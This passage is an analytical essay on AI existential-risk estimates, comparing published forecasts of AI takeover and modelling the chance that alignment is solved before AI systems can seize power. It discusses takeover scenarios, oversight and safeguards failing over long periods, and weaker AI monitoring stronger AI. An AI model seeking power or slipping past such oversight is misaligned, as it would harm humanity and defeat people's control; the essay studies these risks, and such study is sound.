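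None of the rows is labelled "alignment". Christiano's 15% is his estimate given that everyone makes a realistic effort to prevent a takeover, which includes whatever alignment work developers finish in time. In the discussion that followed, he said the figure would be more like 50% with no effort at all, and that the probability of an eventual takeover would be perhaps 80–90% if nobody ever made an effort. The 35 points between 50% and 15% are his rough allowance for all the precautions together. He didn't say how much of that comes from solving alignment and how much from monitoring, regulation or plain caution. He also warned that "no effort" is hard to define, since companies have to make their products behave well enough to sell.

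Someone who wants a figure for the remaining risk can try to take the takeovers out. Picture 100 futures in the proportions that Christiano gave. In 46 of them humanity has irreversibly damaged its future, and in 15 of those the cause is a takeover by systems that humans built. Removing these 15 leaves 85 futures, of which 46 − 15 = 31 go badly:

(46 − 15) / 85 = 31 / 85 ≈ 36%

The 31 still include seven takeovers by later systems. Removing these as well gives

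(46 − 22) / 78 = 24 / 78 ≈ 31%

Subtracting 22 from 46 gives 24%, the share of all futures that go badly without a takeover. To get the probability of a bad future given no takeover, that 24% has to be divided by the 78% of futures without one.

Whether 36% or 31% applies depends on how long alignment has to last. A method that works on the first dangerous systems but not on their successors corresponds roughly to 36%, and one that keeps working to 31%. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Christiano asked people to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days.

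Christiano never stated either of these conditional figures, and both assume only that AI doesn't take over, not that alignment is solved. AI might not take over because developers aligned it, it was too weak, other safeguards held, or people were lucky. Suppose that among the 85 futures without an early takeover, developers solved alignment in time in 60 and didn't in the other 25. If the 31 bad futures include all 25 unsolved ones, only 6 of the 60 solved futures go badly, and the remaining risk with alignment solved is 10%. If all 31 are among the solved ones, it is 52%. Christiano's published numbers are compatible with both.

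The subtraction also assumes that solving alignment would leave the other dangers unchanged, but AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a tyrant or a terrorist. A reader who needs the remaining risk is better off with an estimate made for that purpose, such as the one by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The calculation does show that Christiano, in 2023, thought a large part of the danger lay outside takeover. One critic was surprised that he rated the risk of humanity "going crazy" after powerful AI about as high as the risk of takeover. Another objected to the word "irreversibly", because it would exclude an immortal dictator who ruled for a thousand years and then fell.

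### Thousands of years

Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive AI over "a few thousand years", which is longer than that dictator's reign. They describe four ways humanity might survive.

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
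- *Oversight*: some of that AI does have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Any one of these four stories is enough to prevent destruction. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that technical plateau fails, times the chance that cultural plateau fails if technical plateau has failed, and so on through all four. The paper works through the estimates of several imaginary people to show how much the inputs matter. The middle columns of the table give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

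| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Another character, who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, should arrive at a risk between 32% and 81%, though the paper prints 24% for the lower end. Cappelen and colleagues don't adopt any of these rows as their own forecast, but they reject the strong optimist's and hold that the risk is at least 5%. They reason that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% leaves a 20% chance that neither happens. That person can get the risk below 5% only by giving alignment and oversight a combined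 chance of success above 75%.

The definition of the alignment story contains no date, but the order of events imposes a deadline. The AI's goals have to be harmless from the moment it becomes able to destroy humanity, and the goals of every later system have to stay harmless for thousands of years. Nobody has to find a method for this, since an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics, or that flew off into space, would satisfy the definition by accident. The definition is therefore stricter than "solved in time", because it covers more than a single moment, but also looser, because it can be met by luck.

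A late solution is hard to place in this scheme. Suppose extremely powerful and misaligned AI appears in 2035, people keep it in check for 25 years, and in 2060 a researcher finds an alignment method that works. Alignment has then failed first and succeeded later. The paper compares its calculation to tossing up to four coins in turn until one lands heads, and a coin that lands tails isn't tossed again. This future fits most naturally under oversight, since oversight kept people alive until 2060.

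Counting a late alignment solution under oversight makes oversight much more plausible, because oversight then has to work only until the solution arrives. One of Cappelen and colleagues' main objections to oversight is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, so even rare failures become likely over thousands of years. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% a year, the risk would be about 95% over 3,000 years, but about 2.5% if a solution arrived after 25 years. An estimator who allows for late solutions should therefore give oversight a higher probability than one who requires it to work alone for the whole period.

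The paper offers an answer to this, although it responds to a slightly different hope. It argues that safety and danger won't grow at the same rate, so new abilities will repeatedly outrun the methods for controlling them. It also argues that success encourages developers to go further. If an indifferent AI left the planet, laboratories would start work on one that they could use. In one of the paper's examples, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030, nobody sees a reason to stop development, and by 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. On this view, the researcher who succeeds in 2060 has met only one of many deadlines. The answer is persuasive if each generation of AI needs a new method. If the first aligned systems can align the next ones, the risk in later periods could fall quickly, and multiplying a constant yearly risk by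 3,000 would be a mistake.

The long period also matters for the plateau stories. Cappelen and colleagues mention the worry that developers will run out of human-written text to train on, and reply that this bears on the next few decades rather than on millennia. Over their period, dangerous AI has to stay permanently out of reach, not just be difficult to build, whereas Carlsmith could count half a century of slow progress as safety.

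The alignment column differs from the probability of solving alignment in the sense used here. An AI that faithfully helped a terrorist to kill everyone would be aligned with its user, but the alignment story would have failed because the AI would have the goal of destroying humanity. Conversely, a world that AI systems governed mildly would be a survival story even though AI had taken over, because mere loss of political control doesn't count as destruction. Setting the alignment column to 100% also makes the final risk zero by definition, whatever the other numbers are, because each story is sufficient for survival in the model.

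### A stage for solving it in time, and one for solving it late

Bentham's Bulldog also multiplied the chances that successive protections fail, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In a reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an alignment researcher named Max asked him what he had meant by each stage and published a paraphrase that Bentham's Bulldog accepted. The last column of the table draws on those answers.

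| What prevents the catastrophe | Chance, if nothing above it has | Danger left | When it has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | The barrier has to last into the very distant future |
| Ordinary training turns out to align them | 70% | 27% | By the time AI could decide to seize power |
| Other alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% | Fast enough, and in every AI that matters |
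| Near-misses alarm people, who shut the AI down and ban it | 60% | 3.2% | After dangerous AI exists but before it can win |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% | Whenever it tries |

For the last stage, he initially gave a 30% chance that superintelligent AI would be unable to defeat humanity, but later cut it to 20% after learning that the data needed to run an AI model could probably fit on a personal computer. On these numbers, the change raises the total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

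The estimate in the third row includes a deadline, though the blogger didn't state it explicitly. He wrote that there is about a 70% chance "that we can solve alignment", which could literally mean that a method exists to be found. Max reports that the blogger meant people will solve the problem fast enough and the solution will reach every AI that matters. The calculation requires this stronger meaning, because the mere existence of a method can't remove 70% of the remaining danger.

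How much this matters is easy to work out. Suppose someone agrees that there is a 70% chance that alignment is solvable by other methods, but gives only even odds that, if so, developers will find and adopt one in time. The chance in the third row drops to 35%, and the total becomes

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 5.6%

The estimate has more than doubled without any new doubt about whether alignment can be done.

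In the fourth row, people can still solve alignment after missing this deadline. No alignment technique has been good enough, but a frightening incident leads governments to shut the systems down and ban them. The ban extends the deadline by slowing progress until people solve alignment "in the long run". If ordinary training counts as a method, the estimate implies that people solve alignment in time in about 82% of all futures (0.9 × 0.91), and that a ban followed by a late solution saves about another 5% (8.1% × 0.6). Bentham's Bulldog doesn't give these two figures, but readers can calculate them because the estimate lists each stage separately. The other three estimates don't allow this.

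Max thinks the 60% for a ban is far too high. The AI has to do something alarming, people have to notice, enough of them have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to keep an existing technology banned almost permanently. Even if each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all of them is about one in three. He also sees a problem with the timing, because to belong in this row rather than the first, the AI must already be superintelligent but still weak enough for people to shut down. Bentham's Bulldog expects the warning to come earlier, when AI has the same desires but less ability. He told Max that the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be enough. But if a ban comes that early, nobody has yet built the superintelligence that the first row was about, and the two rows begin to overlap.

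Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy" is the mistake of reaching a low probability for an event by splitting it into many steps and giving each a moderate chance. The mistake can push a risk estimate up or down. Someone who listed every year of the next century and gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each would arrive at a 63% chance of extinction, perhaps without having thought about any particular year. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he avoided the error because he estimated each stage assuming that the earlier ones had failed.

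That is the right procedure, but Max finds evidence that Bentham's Bulldog didn't fully follow it. Among his reasons for expecting other alignment methods to work, Bentham's Bulldog lists directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments. But this stage of the calculation assumes that such training has already failed, so the estimate has to rest on his other reasons, such as detecting lies from an AI's internal workings or using AI to do much of the alignment research. The second of these depends on a timing assumption, that people will have years in which AI can help but can't yet take over. Max would merge the two alignment stages, which leaves the result at 91% but makes it harder to count the same evidence twice. He conceded that some of his other criticisms were mistaken after a commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used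 the name of one training technique to mean current methods in general.

The 2.6% covers only misalignment. Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. The two figures can't simply be added, because the 8% is for "the near future" and his stages have no time limit. He also didn't say how the 8% would change if developers solved alignment, so it may not be the risk he thinks would remain.

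### Questions to put to an estimate

Published figures often come without answers to these questions. A reader who can't find an answer can at least do the calculation both ways.

1. When does the period begin and end? A catastrophe just after the end date counts as safety, and a window that opens with the arrival of powerful AI can't be compared directly with one that closes in a fixed year.
2. Does the total include futures in which dangerous AI never arrives? If so, divide by the chance that it does arrive before comparing the figure with someone else's. Some forecasters help by giving separate risks for early and late AGI.
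3. What does "aligned" mean here? It may mean that an AI does what its user wants, that it doesn't seek power, or only that it has no wish to kill everyone.
4. Which word carries the timing? Where an author writes "can solve", "solvable" or "hard", substitute "will have solved and put into use before AI systems can take over", and consider whether the author would keep the same number.
5. If someone found a working method one year after the first dangerous system appeared, which number in the calculation would change? If none would, the estimate treats late solutions as useless, or its author didn't think about them.
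6. Who has to use the method, and for how long? One careful company on one day is a much weaker requirement than every developer for a century.
7. Does the figure already allow for the work that people are likely to do? An estimate that assumes realistic efforts has some chance of success inside it, and discounting it again for expected progress counts that progress twice.
8. Did the author estimate the remaining risk, or did somebody subtract one published number from another? Subtraction gives the risk without takeover, and only under the assumption that the other dangers stay the same.

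## Arguments that confuse solvable with solved in time

Some people argue that alignment can be solved and conclude that AI is fairly safe. Others argue that a solution will come too late and conclude that alignment can't be solved at all. Both arguments depend on the same unstated premise, that if alignment can be solved, it will be solved in time.

### Two inferences with the same gap

The optimistic inference has this form:

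1. Alignment is solvable.
2. If developers solve alignment, AI systems are unlikely to take over.
3. Therefore, AI systems are unlikely to take over.

The first line sets no date, but the second is plausible only if developers use a working method before the deadline. The missing premise is that if a method exists, developers will find it and use it in time.

The pessimistic inference is shorter:

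1. Developers will not solve alignment in time.
2. Therefore, alignment can't be solved.

The missing premise here is that developers would solve alignment in time if it could be solved. The optimist's argument needs the same premise, so only someone who accepts it can use either argument.

The premise that alignment is solvable can also be uncertain. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is solvable, and a 50% chance that developers will solve it in time if it is. The chance that they solve it in time is then 45%, so an optimist who used the 90% figure instead would be far too confident. The remaining 55% consists of a 45% chance that alignment is solvable but not solved in time and a 10% chance that it is unsolvable. Learning that developers will miss the deadline should therefore be only weak evidence that alignment is unsolvable, raising the chance from 10% to 10/55,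 or about 18%.

If the chance of solving a solvable problem in time is 95%, both inferences become much stronger. Developers then solve alignment in time in 85.5% of futures, and a missed deadline raises the chance that alignment is unsolvable to 10/14.5, or about 69%.

Readers can mistake a claim that alignment is feasible for a prediction that it will be achieved. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed values for millions of years. This requires AI that stays loyal to those values, and they suspect that people could align it adequately "given sufficient time and effort". They add that whether this will happen is a different question, which they don't address. One reader still paraphrased the essay as saying "we will be able to align AI", which changed "could" to "will", and so thought it was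 at odds with the usual warnings that alignment won't work. Another reader pointed out that the pessimists mostly agree that alignment is feasible.

Progress can be misread in the same way. In one online exchange, a participant said that the trend in alignment was positive and that researchers were much closer to a solution than ten years earlier. Another replied that he could accept both claims and still think the trends pointed to solving alignment in 200 years and reaching superintelligent capabilities in 14. He granted that progress might speed up, but said that was a different argument. The first participant then estimated that the work was 50–70% complete. Even if correct, that estimate doesn't show whether the rest would be finished before superintelligent capabilities arrive.

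### Solvable, but perhaps too late

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky denies that any of the difficulties he lists are impossible to overcome in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that actually work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Even without the textbook, he thinks ordinary human science could do it in a hundred years with unlimited retries, but he doesn't expect people to get the hundred years or the retries.

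He would settle for a powerful AGI that carries out one enormous engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. The task has to be big enough to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world, because he thinks competition sets the time limit. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. An agreement among all the powerful developers to hold back would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

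Yudkowsky expects alignment methods to come late, and he cites the history of the ReLU, a simple function that researchers took decades to adopt. One critic has replied that such insights take decades on average because the chance of finding one at any given time is small, so somebody could still find one tomorrow. For example, if the chance is 3% a year, researchers have about a 50% chance of waiting more than 23 years, but a 26% chance of finding the idea within ten. The ReLU's history is therefore a reason to fear that alignment methods will come late, but it doesn't show that they will.

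Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in 2023 that alignment was solvable but that the field was not on track to solve it. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers worldwide, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven people. But he said that the effort put into alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to align AGI was almost no evidence that the problem was intractable.

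Aschenbrenner nevertheless put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 20 years at only about 5%. He gave reasons to expect a solution in time, so his estimate was not just the optimistic inference from solvable to solved. He expected society to react to AI as it had reacted to Covid in early 2020, when America went from dismissing the virus to locking down within a couple of weeks. He also hoped that alignment would attract many more machine learning researchers as people recognized the danger. These reasons are open to doubt, because even a society that reacts as quickly as it did to Covid can't make researchers produce a discovery on request.

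Leike was more optimistic about alignment in January 2026 than he had ever been, but he also wrote in *Alignment is not solved*, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." He warned that as AI does more of AI research, its capabilities might improve much faster, leaving little time to work out how to align superintelligence. According to Transformer, Greenblatt wrote that the existential risk from misalignment could be reduced to 7% given international coordination and significant investment in safety, so that figure applies only if both happen.

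Yudkowsky, Aschenbrenner and Leike all think alignment is probably solvable. Their outlooks differ because they disagree about how soon the deadline will come, how much people can learn from weaker systems, and how hard everyone will try.

### What "in principle" can mean

People often claim that alignment is solvable "in principle" without explaining the phrase. In a 2025 online discussion, someone who had often heard researchers make this confident claim asked what they meant by it. The answers and follow-up questions revealed at least three meanings.

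- *Logically possible*: there is no contradiction in the idea of a world where people have solved alignment.
- *Reachable from here*: some sequence of events could lead from the present world to one with aligned AI.
- *Findable by people*: human researchers could discover a method, given enough time and effort.

One participant, who defended the logical meaning, illustrated how weak it is. Suppose people would have solved alignment only if Abraham Lincoln had not been assassinated in 1865. In this participant's sense, alignment would then be solvable in principle, although nobody alive today could solve it. Another participant called alignment solvable if an aligned AI is among the possible mathematical objects and could run on a real computer, whether or not humans can find it.

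Something can also be reachable but practically impossible to find. Anyone could open a safe with thirty dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, this afternoon by setting the dials correctly. But trying every combination, at a billion a second, would take about 30 trillion years. If alignment were like this, a method would exist that developers could use as soon as they had it, but they would have almost no chance of finding it.

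Only the third meaning gives much support to a forecast that developers will solve alignment in time, and even then they may not have "enough time". In Yudkowsky's example, finding the methods could take a century and using them six months. If dangerous AI is ten years away, that is plenty of time to use the methods but perhaps not enough to find them.

*The control problem*, an essay on whether the problem is unsolved or unsolvable, disputes that any method exists for keeping AGI safe. It defines AGI as machinery that learns, maintains itself and produces its own parts without human help, and "staying safe" as keeping the long-term chance that it causes human extinction below some acceptable limit. The essay claims that nobody could ever soundly guarantee this, because the machinery can detect and correct only a small part of its own effects on the world. It also claims that the chance of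 extinction approaches certainty over time. It argues that whatever helps the machinery last and spread tends to persist, so over many generations the machinery would change the planet to suit itself, and computer hardware works in a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can survive.

The essay bases its case for impossibility on the limits of control, not on slow progress. It does mention that two decades of work have not solved the problem, and it compares alignment researchers to people who spent their lives trying to build perpetual motion machines, which could suggest the pessimistic inference. But it also says explicitly that, going by historical cases, the problem could turn out to be solvable and just very hard, as flying machines were. It leaves out the formal reasoning for impossibility, so readers can't check whether the argument works. It reasonably proposes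 that funders who have spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that a solution exists should spend a few million investigating whether one does.

One reader agreed that containing an increasingly intelligent AI would probably fail, but said that an aligned AI would keep steering the world towards good outcomes even after it was out of containment. The essay would have to answer that the pressures on the AI's hardware eventually overcome its goals. This might be true over ten thousand years and false over a hundred. Developers could then solve alignment in time, with a method that prevents a takeover when AI systems first become capable of one, even if the essay is right that no method works forever.

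Other people doubt that alignment is possible because human values are too varied and conflicting for any AI to satisfy all of them. This may be a good reason to doubt that AI could serve everyone at once, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could do what its users intend without seeking power against them.

### When an easy problem is enough

In ordinary life, it is often reasonable to infer that a solvable problem will be solved in time. If engineers can repair a bridge in an afternoon, and no heavy lorry is due for a month, they will probably repair it in time. Someone could argue that the same is true of alignment, and that if it is easy enough, knowing it is solvable is strong evidence that developers will solve it in time.

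Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, discusses the difficulty of alignment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) using a scale by his colleague Chris Olah. The scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open question in computer science) to impossible. Hubinger says that if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than the steam engine, and he doesn't expect them to fail. But he isn't confident that it is this easy. He thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, and warns that companies in a race might not have time to do everything at the end.

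*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that people would still be likely to die even if alignment were that easy. The French inventor Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot spent four years developing a steam-powered vehicle, which appeared in 1769, but he neglected to give it brakes and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Earlier steam devices, such as pumps, had not needed brakes. AI developers could similarly overlook something simple that no weaker model had needed, and a superintelligence might not let them fix it afterwards. They might also know exactly how to align the system but skip the work because a competitor was close behind.

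Some readers objected that Olah's scale already accounts for these difficulties. They said that a problem that requires getting everything right on the first attempt is harder than a steam engine. Another reader doubted the word "likely", because new faults can appear at any step without being probable at every step. The post gives a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment if alignment is easy and the methods for weaker systems also work on superintelligence. That is a high risk, but survival is still likely in this case.

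The objection about the scale shows that "easy" can mean two things. If it means that developers will solve the problem under real conditions and by their actual deadline, then easy problems are solved in time by definition, and the difficult part is showing that alignment is easy in this sense. If it means that the work takes little total effort, an easy problem can still go unsolved for a long time.

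*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) estimates the effort required for several levels of Olah's scale. The estimates are rough because most of them came from AI models, whose answers about the work on alignment differed considerably.

| Problem | Person-years of work | Time taken so far | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines reasonably safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years | Yes |
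| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million | About 70 years | Yes |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years | No |
| AI alignment and safety | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years | No |

Total effort is a poor guide to when a problem will be solved. Steam engine safety took less than a hundredth of the effort of Apollo and the rocketry before it, but almost three times as long. Few people worked on it for most of that period, and they had to develop thermodynamics along the way. P versus NP has taken even less effort so far, but few people are qualified to work on it, and it may need an idea that hiring more mathematicians wouldn't produce.

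The post concludes that alignment is probably easier than Apollo and guesses that it is 10–20% complete, but its answer to whether the work will be done in time is "Very likely not." A calculation shows how both can be true. If 10,000 person-years have completed 10–20% of the work, another 40,000 to 90,000 remain. A field of 1,000 full-time researchers would need 40 to 90 years, and a field of 10,000 would need four to nine, if they could divide the work efficiently. The post recommends at least doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

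Often nobody knows in advance how much effort a problem will take. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about setting priorities when the chances of success are unknown, gives economically efficient fusion power as an example. Someone could be almost sure that engineers can build such a reactor but have little idea whether it will take twenty years or a hundred. For a problem like this, knowing that it can be solved is weak evidence that it will be solved by any particular deadline.

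The optimistic inference can be defended when the remaining work is small compared with what people can do before the deadline, they would notice a mistake while they could still correct it, and the developers who matter are willing to use the result. The defence is strongest if existing methods are already nearly good enough. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that he did so even assuming no further progress on alignment. He therefore isn't confusing solvable with solved in time, because his lower figure doesn't depend on anyone making a discovery before the deadline. He could still be wrong about how well existing methods will work on stronger systems.

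### The substitution test

The substitution that helps in reading a published estimate also works on a whole argument. Readers can add the deadline to every line, so that "solved" becomes "solved by the deadline" and "solvable" becomes "will be solved by the deadline". They can then check whether the reasons given for each premise still support the reworded version.

With the moment when AI systems can take over as the deadline, the optimistic inference becomes:

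1. Developers will be using a working alignment method before AI systems can take over.
2. If they are, AI systems are unlikely to take over.
3. Therefore, AI systems are unlikely to take over.

The conclusion now follows, but the first premise needs different evidence. People who say that alignment is solvable in principle sometimes note that humans can align with one another, or that engineers have solved other problems that once seemed impossible. These are reasons to think a method exists, but they don't show when someone will find it, since people dreamed of flying for centuries before anyone built an aeroplane.

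Leike's plan to automate alignment research depends on a more careful argument. He says that if humans can figure out how to align superintelligence, an automated researcher as good as a human can too. With the deadline added, the claim becomes that if humans would figure it out before superintelligence arrives, so would an automated researcher. That may be true, but it doesn't help if humans would need forty years and have only five. The automated researchers would then have to work eight times as fast as the human field for all five years. Leike gives some reason to expect a speed-up, since Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already writes almost all of the research code. But he acknowledges that AI could also speed up the work that brings superintelligence closer. To show that alignment would be solved in time, his argument needs an extra premise about which kind of research AI speeds up more.

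Some conclusions don't depend on when alignment is solved. Finnveden and colleagues ask what AGI would make feasible, so they only need it to be true that people could align it eventually. Similarly, someone who wants to show that alignment research isn't attempting the impossible only has to show that a method exists.

One way to test the pessimistic inference is to check whether the evidence shows that alignment cannot be solved or only that it will not be solved by the deadline. A shortage of researchers, a race between companies and rapid progress in AI are reasons to expect a late solution, but not reasons to think that no solution exists. The difference matters because a pause in AI development helps researchers finish only if a solution exists. If none does, people would have to permanently avoid building the AI systems that need alignment.

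## Calculating the chance that a solution comes first

A pause gives researchers more time, but how much that raises their chance of success depends on how fast they are working and how soon the deadline would otherwise have come. A simple model with four inputs estimates the increase and shows which inputs matter most.

### The basic model

- *q* is the chance that alignment is solvable.
- *s* is the yearly rate at which a solution arrives, if one exists.
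- *d* is the yearly rate at which the deadline arrives, whichever deadline the estimator has chosen.
- *L* is the adoption lag in years.

A rate of 0.1 means an event that hasn't happened yet has roughly a 10% chance of happening in the next year. The average wait is ten years, though half of all waits are shorter than seven. The model assumes both rates stay constant and the two dates are independent, so an early deadline doesn't make an early solution any more or less likely.

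Ignore the lag at first. If one red car passes a house for every two blue ones, the next car to pass is red a third of the time. In the same way, if a solution exists, it comes before the deadline with probability s/(s + d). The deadline then has to hold off for another L years while developers adopt the method. The chance of that is exp(−dL), which means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −dL. Multiplying by the chance that a solution exists gives

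chance of solving alignment in time = q × s/(s + d) × exp(−dL)

Suppose q is 0.9, s is 0.1, d is 0.2 and L is one year. On average the solution would take ten years and the deadline five. The chance is

0.9 × 0.1/0.3 × exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.9 × 0.333 × 0.819 ≈ 25%

If research never stops and the discovery rate stays constant, somebody will eventually find any method that exists, so the chance of ever solving alignment is 90%. If missing the deadline always caused immediate extinction, research would end at the deadline, and the chance of ever finding a method would be 30%.

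| What happens | Share of futures |
|---|---|
| Developers find a method and adopt it in time | 25% |
| They find a method before the deadline but adopt it too late | 5% |
| A method exists, but the deadline comes before anyone finds it | 60% |
| No method exists | 10% |

Most of the failures are in the third row. Becoming certain that alignment was solvable would raise the answer only from 25% to 27%. Changes to the other inputs have much larger effects.

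| Change to the example | Chance of solving alignment in time |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Alignment is certainly solvable | 27% |
| Developers adopt the method at once | 30% |
| Adoption takes five years | 11% |
| Solutions arrive at twice the rate | 37% |
| The deadline arrives at half the rate | 41% |
| Both rates are four times as high | 13% |

Halving d helps slightly more than doubling s. Both make the race even, but a slower deadline also leaves more time for adoption.

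In the last row, both kinds of research go four times as fast, and the chance falls below 25% even though their relative speed is unchanged. This is because adoption still takes a year, while the deadline is now on average only 15 months away. To get back to 25% with the same deadline, alignment research would have to go about twelve times as fast as in the original example. If adoption and both kinds of research all went four times as fast, the chance would stay at 25%, but it is doubtful that adoption could speed up that much where it depends on laws, negotiations between governments or the replacement of equipment.

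The formula assumes that the date of the deadline is unknown. For a known deadline exactly T years away, where T is longer than the lag L, the chance is q × (1 − exp(−s(T − L))). With the same inputs and a known deadline five years away, the chance is 30%, compared with 25% for a random deadline with the same average wait. The chance is lower for the random deadline because it often comes early, and the extra years when it comes late don't fully make up for that.

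According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", rather than the single year Larsen fears. In the example, a deadline exactly one year away leaves no chance of solving alignment in time, because adopting a solution takes the whole year. With a deadline ten years away, the chance is 53%. These figures are not the co-authors', and they depend on alignment research continuing at the same rate during the slowdown.

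### More than one deadline

An estimate that covers several generations of AI needs a chance for each of them. If developers have a 95% chance of aligning each generation in time, given that they succeeded with the earlier ones, the chance that they succeed five times in a row is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

For ten generations it is 60%. To have a 95% chance of getting through five, they would need about 99% at each.

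The condition "given that they succeeded with the earlier ones" can change the result a lot. Suppose the main uncertainty is whether a certain kind of method works at all on systems smarter than people. Success with the first such system would then be evidence that the method will work on the rest, and an estimator might give 95% for the first and 99% for each of the next four, for a product of 91%. The product would be lower than 77% if each generation was harder to test than the last, or if early success made developers bolder, as Cappelen and colleagues expect.

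### Where constant rates go wrong

A constant s implies that researchers are as likely to find a solution next year as in a year two decades from now. Their yearly chance might instead rise as the field grows and its tools improve, or fall once they have tried all the easy ideas.

The estimate of s should also fall as years pass without a solution, even if the true rate stays the same. Suppose someone thinks s is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, which averages 0.1. After ten years without a solution, the probability of the slower rate rises from 50% to 83%, and the average falls to about 0.05.

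The assumption that the two dates are independent is also doubtful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note by its own account, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought expects takeover to be less likely in the later worlds, because people will have spent more money and effort on preventing it, scientists will have had up to eighteen more years to discover something useful, and AI will probably improve more slowly after it starts doing its own research. A late deadline would therefore tend to coincide with better alignment work.

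But Forethought also suggests that alignment could be easier if superintelligence comes soon, because it would probably be built on current methods. Current models learn from human text, which may make human values unusually easy to teach them, whereas an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games might be much harder to align. Automation can also link the date of superintelligence to the date alignment is solved, if it speeds up both capabilities and alignment research.

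To see how much this matters, suppose s is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and d is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.2, and q and L are unchanged.

| How the rates go together | Chance of solving alignment in time |
|---|---|
| Fast alignment research goes with a slow deadline | 35% |
| The two rates are unrelated | 29% |
| Fast alignment research goes with a fast deadline | 23% |

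An estimator who supplies only the two averages can't tell these cases apart. It is safer to describe a few whole scenarios, calculate the chance in each and average the results.

The third fault concerns help from AI. Forethought thinks the most viable ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, protect important computer systems and do alignment research. If researchers can't find a method without such models, s is close to zero until they arrive, and the chance of success depends on how long people have between then and the deadline. If they have two years, AI help raises s to 0.5, and q and L are still 0.9 and one year, the chance is 35%. With four years, it doubles to 70%. A ten-year pause before the useful models existed would add nothing in this version of the calculation.

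This is an extreme case, since people can use an earlier pause to train researchers, write laws and improve security. But it means two policies that delay superintelligence by the same amount can have very different effects on the chance of a solution.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody has a good way of measuring s for an unsolved problem. Cotton-Barratt suggests starting from the amount of work the problem needs, which is easier to reason about. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, he supposes that people solve a problem once their total work on it reaches some threshold. They don't know where the threshold is, perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that, for any amount of work X, they should give at most a 30% chance that the threshold lies between X and ten times X.

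His simplest model spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. If x is the least work that could plausibly be enough and y is the most, the chance of success by the time people have done z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Each doubling of the total work then adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 person-years to 2,000 helps as much as going from a million to two million.

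Suppose that alignment, if solvable, needs between 1,000 and 10 million person-years of work, with a 25% chance for each of the four factors of ten in that range. Suppose also that the field has done 10,000 person-years without success. This rules out the first factor of ten, so each of the remaining three now has a 33% chance, and each doubling within them has about a 10% chance.

A field of 1,000 researchers would bring the total to 20,000 person-years in a decade, which is one doubling and gives a 10% chance of success. The next decade would add only about 6 percentage points. A field of 10,000 would bring the total to 110,000 person-years in the first decade and have a 35% chance, so ten times as many people would make success three and a half times as likely.

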